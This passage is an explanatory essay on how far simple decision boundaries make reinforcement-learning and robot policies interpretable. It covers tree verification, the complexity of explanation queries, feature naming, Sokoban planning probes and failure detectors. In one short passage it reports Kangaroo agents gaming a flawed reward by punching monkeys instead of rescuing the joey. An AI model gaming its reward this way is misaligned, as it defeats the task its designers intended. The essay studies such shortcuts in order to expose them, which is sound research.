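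Comparisons are more informative when fewer things change at once. Bastani and colleagues also distilled a Pong tree with plain DAgger. It earned the same perfect return as their other tree, but it had 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many, and took 36 to 40 seconds per state to check, about thirteen times as long.

Chang and colleagues gave the same solver a network and an exactly equivalent oblique tree. The tree was up to 21 times faster to verify in MountainCar and up to twice as fast in CartPole. The decision boundaries were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the internal variables that a solver needs for a network's hidden units. They used their own solver, and a modern network verifier might narrow the gap. But as long as verification time depends on how the policy is represented, it fails premise 2 as a measure of the policy's boundaries.

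### From one decision to a whole episode

Proving that a lander never crashes is harder than proving that it never fires a certain engine in a certain region, because the proof has to follow the physics over many steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that safety is undecidable in general for systems controlled by decision trees, even with the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. Over a limited number of steps the problem is PSPACE-complete, and most theorists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

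Even very small policies run into this difficulty. Chang and colleagues took a MountainCar network with one hidden unit and an equivalent tree with three leaves, and asked whether the car reaches the flag from every start in a narrow band. When they gave the solver the whole episode as one formula, it took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) once the episode exceeded 38 steps for the network or 64 for the tree. They could handle many more steps by computing the reachable states one or two steps at a time.

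*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checks the safety of tree policies with single-variable tests. The program starts with a box that contains all the initial states and cuts it wherever a boundary of the tree passes through. It moves each piece forward by one step under that piece's action, draws a new box around the result and repeats. Simple boundaries help because a box that lies inside one leaf needs no cutting. The new boxes are slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm.

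König and colleagues checked six CartPole policies with average returns of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed a ten-step check, the length that Bastani and colleagues had used for their CartPole proof. None was proved safe for 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27. The researchers confirmed that two of the trees are unsafe by finding episodes that fail before step 200. One of these trees fails even though it is only three tests deep and so has at most eight leaves. The other fails from 12 of 100 million random starts, so a trial of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

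The counterexamples are also useful for training. König and colleagues traced each one back to earlier states and started half of the new training episodes there. In 53 of 60 runs on the continuous version of MountainCar, this turned unsafe trees into trees proved safe for all 200 steps. In CartPole, the average number of proved steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. Most CartPole runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

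### Three questions about a decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare models by how hard it is in the worst case to answer questions about their decisions, instead of by solver times. They call one class of models more interpretable than another on a given question if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One class of models they study is the perceptron, a network without hidden layers, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and so has one flat boundary.

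For example, let a perceptron fire the main engine if $3a+2b+c\ge4$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if the lander is falling fast, near the ground and above the pad, and 0 otherwise. When all three are true, the sum is 6 and the engine fires. Barceló and colleagues study three main queries:

- The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs that we have to flip to change the decision. Here it is one, because without $a$ the sum is only 3.
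- A *minimum sufficient reason* is a smallest set of inputs that settles the decision whatever the others are. Here $a$ and $b$ are enough, since they already add up to 5, and no single input is.
- *Counting completions* means fixing some inputs and counting the ways to fill in the rest that give a yes. If we fix $a=1$, three of the four combinations of $b$ and $c$ fire the engine.

They also consider the easier task of checking whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason.

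| Query | Decision trees | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Theorists believe the other complexity classes have no polynomial algorithms, and that $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P are harder than NP. Networks are the hardest models to check on every query except counting, where perceptrons are equally hard. Neither trees nor perceptrons are easiest on every query.

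Counting the input combinations that lead to a "yes" is easy for a tree because its leaves do not overlap, so a program can count the combinations in each "yes" leaf and add them up. For a perceptron, the program has to count the sets of weights that reach the threshold, which is a version of the knapsack problem, although Barceló and colleagues show that a good approximation is easy to compute. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, is easier for a perceptron than for a tree. For a perceptron, the program can take the inputs that contribute most to the decision until the rest cannot overturn it. For a tree, the set has to rule out every leaf with the opposite answer, and one input may rule out several leaves, so finding the smallest set is a covering problem.

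This ranking differs from the human one. Participants in Silva and colleagues' study were slower with a perceptron (a network with no hidden layer) than with a tree, but a computer finds the smallest sufficient reason more easily for a perceptron than for a tree. Asking for the minimum change is a kind of counterfactual question, the kind Lage and colleagues' participants found hardest, but a program can answer it quickly for both trees and perceptrons.

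The table can also mislead when the models differ in size. A perceptron with 41 equal weights can compute whether most of its 41 inputs are "yes". A tree that computes the same function can output "yes" only after finding 21 "yes" inputs, so each "yes" leaf covers at most $2^{20}$ of the $2^{40}$ input combinations with that output. The tree therefore needs at least $2^{20}$ leaves of each kind, "yes" and "no", or more than two million in all. A check that runs in time polynomial in the size of this tree may still take very long.

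Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they note that their results depend on the choice of queries. The results also concern the worst case over a whole class of models, so a particular network may be easy to check.

Later theory is less favourable to simple models. A sufficient reason that settles the decision only with high probability can be shorter and therefore more useful. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that finding such a reason with no superfluous inputs is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. The same task takes polynomial time if the reason must settle the decision with certainty. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines models that combine several simpler ones. Most queries still take polynomial time for a fixed number of trees, but checking a sufficient reason becomes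 intractable with only two linear models, so a policy built from two flat boundaries can be much harder to check than either part alone.

### Five hundred random queries

Kohler and colleagues compared verification time with their two proxies for interpretability, inference time and program size. For each task, they drew 500 queries, each with a random region of states and a random set of actions, and ran a network verifier on the distilled networks. They reported times only for queries with the answer "no", since a proof of safety requires that answer. Networks that scored as more interpretable on either proxy were much faster to verify, and the researchers took this as support for the proxies.

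The experiment left out trees because they need different software, so it cannot show that trees are easier to check than networks. Even among networks, the result was almost inevitable, because adding units lengthens the program, slows each decision and increases the number of on-off patterns. All three measures therefore rise together whether or not people find the policy harder to follow. The experiment also kept only the "no" answers, so different networks may have been timed on different questions.

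Barceló and colleagues prove that the queries for networks are among the hardest problems in classes such as NP. Kohler and colleagues say this work shows that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with a network's parameters, but the proof makes such growth likely in the worst case and does not establish it. Random queries are also unlikely to match the dangers an operator cares about, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover all risks is an open problem.

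### Proofs about policies that nobody can read

Katz and colleagues describe large networks as incomprehensible to people, yet they proved properties of the collision-avoidance networks. A tree can also be too large for almost anyone to keep track of, even though a program can go through its leaves one by one. For example, Bastani and colleagues distilled a HalfCheetah policy into a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

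Checking a policy by computer adds most to understanding when people can also read the policy. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The researchers studied this case, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail from that starting position, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others.

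The solver found the failure because someone had asked whether the tree could lose. The Pong program tested the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's, but a robustness query would have returned only the distance to the nearest state where the action changes. Someone would have had to suspect that the opponent's position mattered before verification could reveal the mistake.

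## What a simple boundary leaves unexplained

We expect someone who understands a policy to be able to work out its action, which is all that premise 4 requires. We also expect them to know what the policy's conditions refer to, why its actions serve the task and which inputs it depends on. An engineer who wants to change the policy may also need to know how the network computes its actions. A policy with simple boundaries can leave all of these questions unanswered.

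### Tests on variables without names

The worked example from Qian and colleagues' MsPacman tree is a path that tests three unnamed features and ends in action 7. The original network chose action 7 in 75,899 (99.7%) of the 76,141 recorded states that follow this path. A reader can therefore predict the network's action in these states almost perfectly without knowing what Ms. Pac-Man is doing.

Qian and colleagues also prompted a language model to translate the path through the tree into a reason that fits the game. Its output was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 stayed below theirs. The prompt contained only the game's name, the feature values and the tree, which gave the model no basis for a better reason.

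Their LunarLander tree also has a path with three tests. It fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the angular velocity is at most 0.02 and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1, so the engine fires when the lander is falling at 0.1 or faster and is not turning too fast in one direction. A reader can question this rule, for example by noticing that the path never tests the height and checking whether the tree does so further down. Path length gives this path and the earlier one the same score.

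A natural reply is that the fault lies in the variables and that researchers can fix it by naming them. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give a procedure for this. They study robot policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each of the policy's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and it is active in some cases and silent in most. The researchers fix a list of concepts in advance, such as "the bowl is grasped". If $F$ is the set of cases in which a feature is active above some level, and $X$ the set in which a concept is true, they compute

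$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F\cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F\cap X|}{|X|}.$$

A feature is named after a concept only if both numbers exceed a minimum, and it keeps that name only if they do so again in episodes that were not used to choose it.

Suppose we tried this on the MsPacman tree and found that feature 13 exceeds 0.81 in 1,000 frames, with a ghost close by in 950 of them. The name "a ghost is close" would have a precision of 0.95, so a reader could trust it when the test passes. But if a ghost is close in 3,800 frames altogether, the recall would be only 0.25. The test would fail in 2,850 frames with a ghost close by, so a reader could not take the other branch to mean that no ghost is close. A tree uses both branches of every test, so its variables need high recall as well as high precision.

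Passing both tests shows only that the feature and the named concept occur together. Ahmed and colleagues therefore held single features at a high value while the robot was running. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in the OpenVLA policy, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from 0–0.25 to 0.92–1. Random features of equal strength did not steer the arm.

This is good evidence that researchers can sometimes give tested names to a network's internal quantities. Naming may not work for a given tree, because a number such as feature 13 can mix several quantities, so that no single name fits. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a study by Swann and colleagues in which at most one in ten features was general and the rest responded to particular episodes or scenes, a result Ahmed and colleagues attribute to how the features were trained and named. The simplicity of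 a tree's boundaries does not show whether its variables have names.

### A curve that one sentence explains

Readable variables are not always enough either. For example, an object of mass 1 moves along a frictionless line, with position $x$ and velocity $v$. A policy can push it with any force $u$ between −1 and 1, and must bring it to rest at $x=0$ as quickly as possible.

At full braking force, the object loses one unit of speed per unit of time, so it stops after a time $|v|$. Its average speed on the way is $|v|/2$, so it covers a distance of $\tfrac12 v^2$. If it approaches from the left, it has to start braking when the remaining distance, $-x$, equals $\tfrac12 v^2$. If it approaches from the right, it has to start at $x=\tfrac12 v^2$. One formula covers both cases:

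$$x = -\tfrac12\, v|v|.$$

The best policy is

$$u = -\operatorname{sign}\!\big(x+\tfrac12\,v|v|\big),$$

with full braking on the curve itself. From rest at $x=-1$, the object accelerates for one unit of time, reaches $x=-0.5$ at velocity 1, brakes for one unit of time and stops at the target. No policy can do this faster. If a trip takes time $T$ and begins and ends at rest, the speed at time $t$ can exceed neither $t$ nor $T-t$, so the object covers at most $T^2/4$. A distance of 1 therefore takes at least 2 units of time.

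A tree with single-variable tests needs many leaves to follow this curve. If positions range from −0.5 to 0.5 and velocities from −1 to 1, the curve joins two opposite corners of the plot. A tree can divide the plot into $k$ strips of equal width in velocity and use one position threshold in each. In a strip centred on velocity $m$, the best simple choice of threshold misclassifies an area of $|m|/k^2$. These areas add up to $1/(2k)$ out of a total of 2, which gives an error of $1/(4k)$, the same as for the diagonal boundary in CartPole. An error of 1% therefore requires 25 strips and 50 leaves, and using strips of uneven width reduces these numbers only slightly.

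A patient reader could use the 50 leaves to predict the right action in 99% of states, but one sentence explains the whole policy: accelerate towards the target, then brake at the last moment that still lets you stop there. This explanation also covers cases that the tree does not. If the engine loses half its force, the stopping distance doubles. Someone who knows the reason for the curve can work out that the new one is $x=-v|v|$, but someone who knows only the 50 thresholds has no way to adjust them. With the weaker engine, an object that starts at rest at −1 and follows the old curve brakes too late and stops a third of a unit beyond the target.

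One could save premise 4 by giving the tree a better variable, but only someone who already understands the task would know to add it. The quantity $x+\tfrac12 v|v|$ is the place where the object would stop if it started braking now. With this variable, a tree needs one test and two leaves, and a reader can see the purpose almost at once. The low leaf count would then result from the understanding of whoever added the variable, so it could not substitute for that understanding.

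The explanation also depends on the task's physics and goal, which the boundaries do not contain. In MountainCar, pushing in the direction of motion builds up the swing that carries the car over the hill. On the frictionless line, the same rule would drive the object away from the target faster and faster. The boundary is $v=0$ in both tasks and is equally simple by every measure, but of the two, the rule works only in MountainCar.

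### The opponent's paddle

Two Pong policies can choose the same action nearly all the time for different reasons. Suppose one moves its paddle towards the height of the ball and the other towards the height of the opponent's paddle. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the two heights nearly always agree. The policies disagree only when the player's paddle is at a height between the ball and the opponent's paddle. Each policy makes a single comparison, so they are equally simple. The policies' boundaries are also nearly identical if we weight states by how often they occur.

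Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that trained Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose actions in stages that people can inspect. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, and fixed functions compute relations between them, such as vertical distance. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and the researchers distil it into a decision tree. When they traced the tree's decision in one state, it compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

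To test the suspicion, they hid the opponent from view while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the SCoBots and for ordinary networks that play from the screen. The unfamiliarity of a missing object may explain part of the drop but not all of it, because Kohler and colleagues' Pong program also lost performance when the opponent was visible but stood still.

Other methods had not revealed the problem. The SCoBots averaged 17.2 out of a possible 21 points in the ordinary game. For the ordinary networks, importance maps highlighted the parts of the screen that affected a decision, and these included the ball and both paddles. This looked reasonable, but the maps don't show how a network uses each object.

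The case counts in favour of readable policies. The fault was exposed by tracing a path through a tree whose variables were named relations between objects. The path was easy to check because it was short, but the total number of leaves was irrelevant, since a huge tree with the same path would have exposed the fault just as well in that state. The relations mattered more, because with only the separate heights as variables, the tree would have needed a staircase of thresholds to compare the paddles. A reader could easily have overlooked that comparison. Delfosse and colleagues also found that removing the relations lowered their trees' scores in six of nine games but significantly affected their networks in only one, because networks can compute differences internally.

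Removing the opponent from the inputs fixed the problem. The new agents scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Rudin and colleagues point out that interpretable models can give people a reason for distrust as easily as a reason for trust. The Pong tree gave a reason for distrust, and the agents improved as a result.

Premise 4 still holds in this example if we take "work out the action" strictly. Someone who could predict the policy's action in every state, including those where the opponent is far from the ball, would know whether it follows the ball or the opponent. Tests on ordinary games can't show that someone can do this, because guessing from the ball's height gives the right answer nearly every time. A test of whether people understand a policy should therefore include states where quantities that usually agree are different.

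Reading a policy's tests helps less when the reward is flawed. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents that learned to stay there and punch. A reader could predict every punch and still assume the kangaroo was clearing her path to the top. After the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, the agents completed the level.

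### Different networks with the same output

Two networks can also have the same boundaries but compute them differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input, just as a plot of a MountainCar policy's actions by position and velocity does.

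One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they found interesting. The other had the same structure but started from random weights and learned by gradient descent to copy the finished picture, a skull. Kumar and colleagues drew each unit's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the other network, the units' outputs form an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

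Changing single weights reveals the difference. In the Picbreeder network, changing one particular weight gradually opens the skull's mouth, whereas in the network trained by gradient descent, changing single weights distorts the picture without any recognisable pattern. The comparison covers only three pictures, and none of the networks controls anything, so we can't tell from it how common such differences are among policies. But it shows that knowing all of a network's outputs isn't always enough to determine its internal organization.

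A follow-up by two of the same researchers links this organization to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

They built one network by hand from this formula and trained others on examples until they computed the same function. They then trained all the networks on positive inputs only, lowering the slope in steps from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back to 1. After 20 such cycles, they measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network still computed the function well there, while the others had lost much more accuracy.

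Part of the advantage may come from size, because the hand-built network uses only a few of its units. When Lehman and Stanley added spare units to Picbreeder networks, the networks forgot more. But ordinary full-size networks forgot less when their initial training penalized asymmetric internal representations, so organization seems to matter apart from size. Organization does not help with every kind of change, since the hand-built network lost its advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not fit the network's symmetry.

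If nobody will change a policy, a defender of premise 4 can reasonably say that none of this matters, since the boundaries determine every action. But the simplicity of the boundaries is a poor guide to what happens when training continues. Two networks with the same boundaries today can respond differently to the same retraining. For example, if an engineer retrains a lander only on approaches from the left, its behaviour on approaches from the right may stay intact or deteriorate.

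### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They asked whether it plans ahead or chooses each move by a learned rule of thumb.

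Each layer of the agent's network has a memory that keeps two sets of 32 numbers for each square of the board. For every square, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from one of these sets whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. A second probe predicted how the agent would enter the square. Both were much more accurate than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a path that a wall would have blocked.

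A probe can detect information that a network does not use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels that could be solved by a short or a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for edits in each of the network's three layers, with edits from random probes for comparison.

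| Edited route | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path | random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box | random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode. A list of its moves would not show this, because "push left" looks the same whether it comes from a plan or from habit.

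The agent also complicates premise 1. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of an episode, its plan improved even though the board had not changed. The agent can therefore make different moves on the same board, depending on how long it has processed that board. A map that determines the agent's actions would have to include its memory as part of the state, which adds 12,288 numbers.

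Even without the memory, the map would be enormous. An 8-by-8 board without inner walls has about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player. A description of how the agent plans is far shorter, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives part of one for a network of the same design. It reports that individual channels of the network's memory store the planned moves in one direction, which made it possible to read the plan without a probe. Clearing the memory stored in the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

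Researchers found patterns in the network's weights that extend a path by one square at a time. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board. A map of its actions on small boards would not have suggested this change. The account is incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

### Policies that act on images and instructions

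Robot policies that act on images and language have no short list of state variables from which to draw a map. Even the Atari networks of Qian and colleagues receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Most points in that space are visual noise, so a count of decision regions would mainly describe images that no camera would record. For natural images, Rudin and colleagues recommend networks whose intermediate steps people can inspect, such as networks that compare the image with known cases or represent different concepts separately.

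Boundary measures can still describe the last stage of a policy if an earlier stage produces named quantities, as in SCoBots. Errors in the earlier stage need a separate test. Delfosse and colleagues made the program that lists objects miss 5% of them and added errors of about three pixels to their positions. Networks that chose actions from these imperfect lists learned about as well as those given accurate lists in every game except Kangaroo.

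We can also vary a few physical quantities and map what the robot does. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a policy that puts a can of soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. Repeating the trial with the basket at many positions would give a two-dimensional map, as readable as the one for MountainCar. It would show whether the arm follows the basket or returns to where the basket stood during training. As with the ball and the opponent's paddle, we can tell which one the policy follows only when the two are in different places. But the map would hold only for that scene, with the same lighting, camera and surrounding objects.

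Grant and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. They recorded the internal activity of the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task and copied it into the network during another. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed a different scene. In two other policies the rates were 52.1% and 57.0%. The researchers conclude that the internal activity encodes fixed positions in the workspace rather than a general idea of the task. However, they overwrote the activity at every step in the part of the network that generates movements. If little computation follows the overwritten layers, the arm would repeat the recorded task's movements whatever the activity represented. The failure with the moved basket is more direct evidence because nobody had interfered with the network.

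Internal features can also distinguish failures that look the same from outside. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's position, or it may have decided to close too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, their program reports an early decision. It computes an alarm score as a weighted sum of measurements $z_j$ of the named features, so the change from the average score splits exactly into one term per measurement:

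$$s-\bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j-\bar{z}_j).$$

For $\pi_{0.5}$, a detector using these scores separated failing from successful episodes with an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a detector using the full internal activity, and produced half as many false alarms. The score-based detector has one flat boundary and named variables, so people can read it more easily than the policy it monitors. But people can still infer the wrong cause from an accurate detector, because a feature may occur alongside failures without causing them, just as the opponent's paddle moved with the ball.

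The original OpenVLA divides each of the robot's continuous movements into numbered intervals, and Grant and colleagues found that the boundaries between these intervals make the policy fragile. When they replaced the policy's internal activity with a close reconstruction, small errors pushed actions into the wrong intervals, and the success rate fell to zero for every layer except the last.

Instructions are even harder to fit into a geometric measure, because sentences have no natural order or distance, so a boundary between them has no length or curvature. Researchers can still hold the scene fixed, change the words and count how often the behaviour changes. When Grant and colleagues gave a version of OpenVLA an empty instruction, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12% in one group of tasks but only from 99.2% to 96% in another. The smaller drop suggests that the scene alone gave the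 policy enough information to complete most of those tasks.
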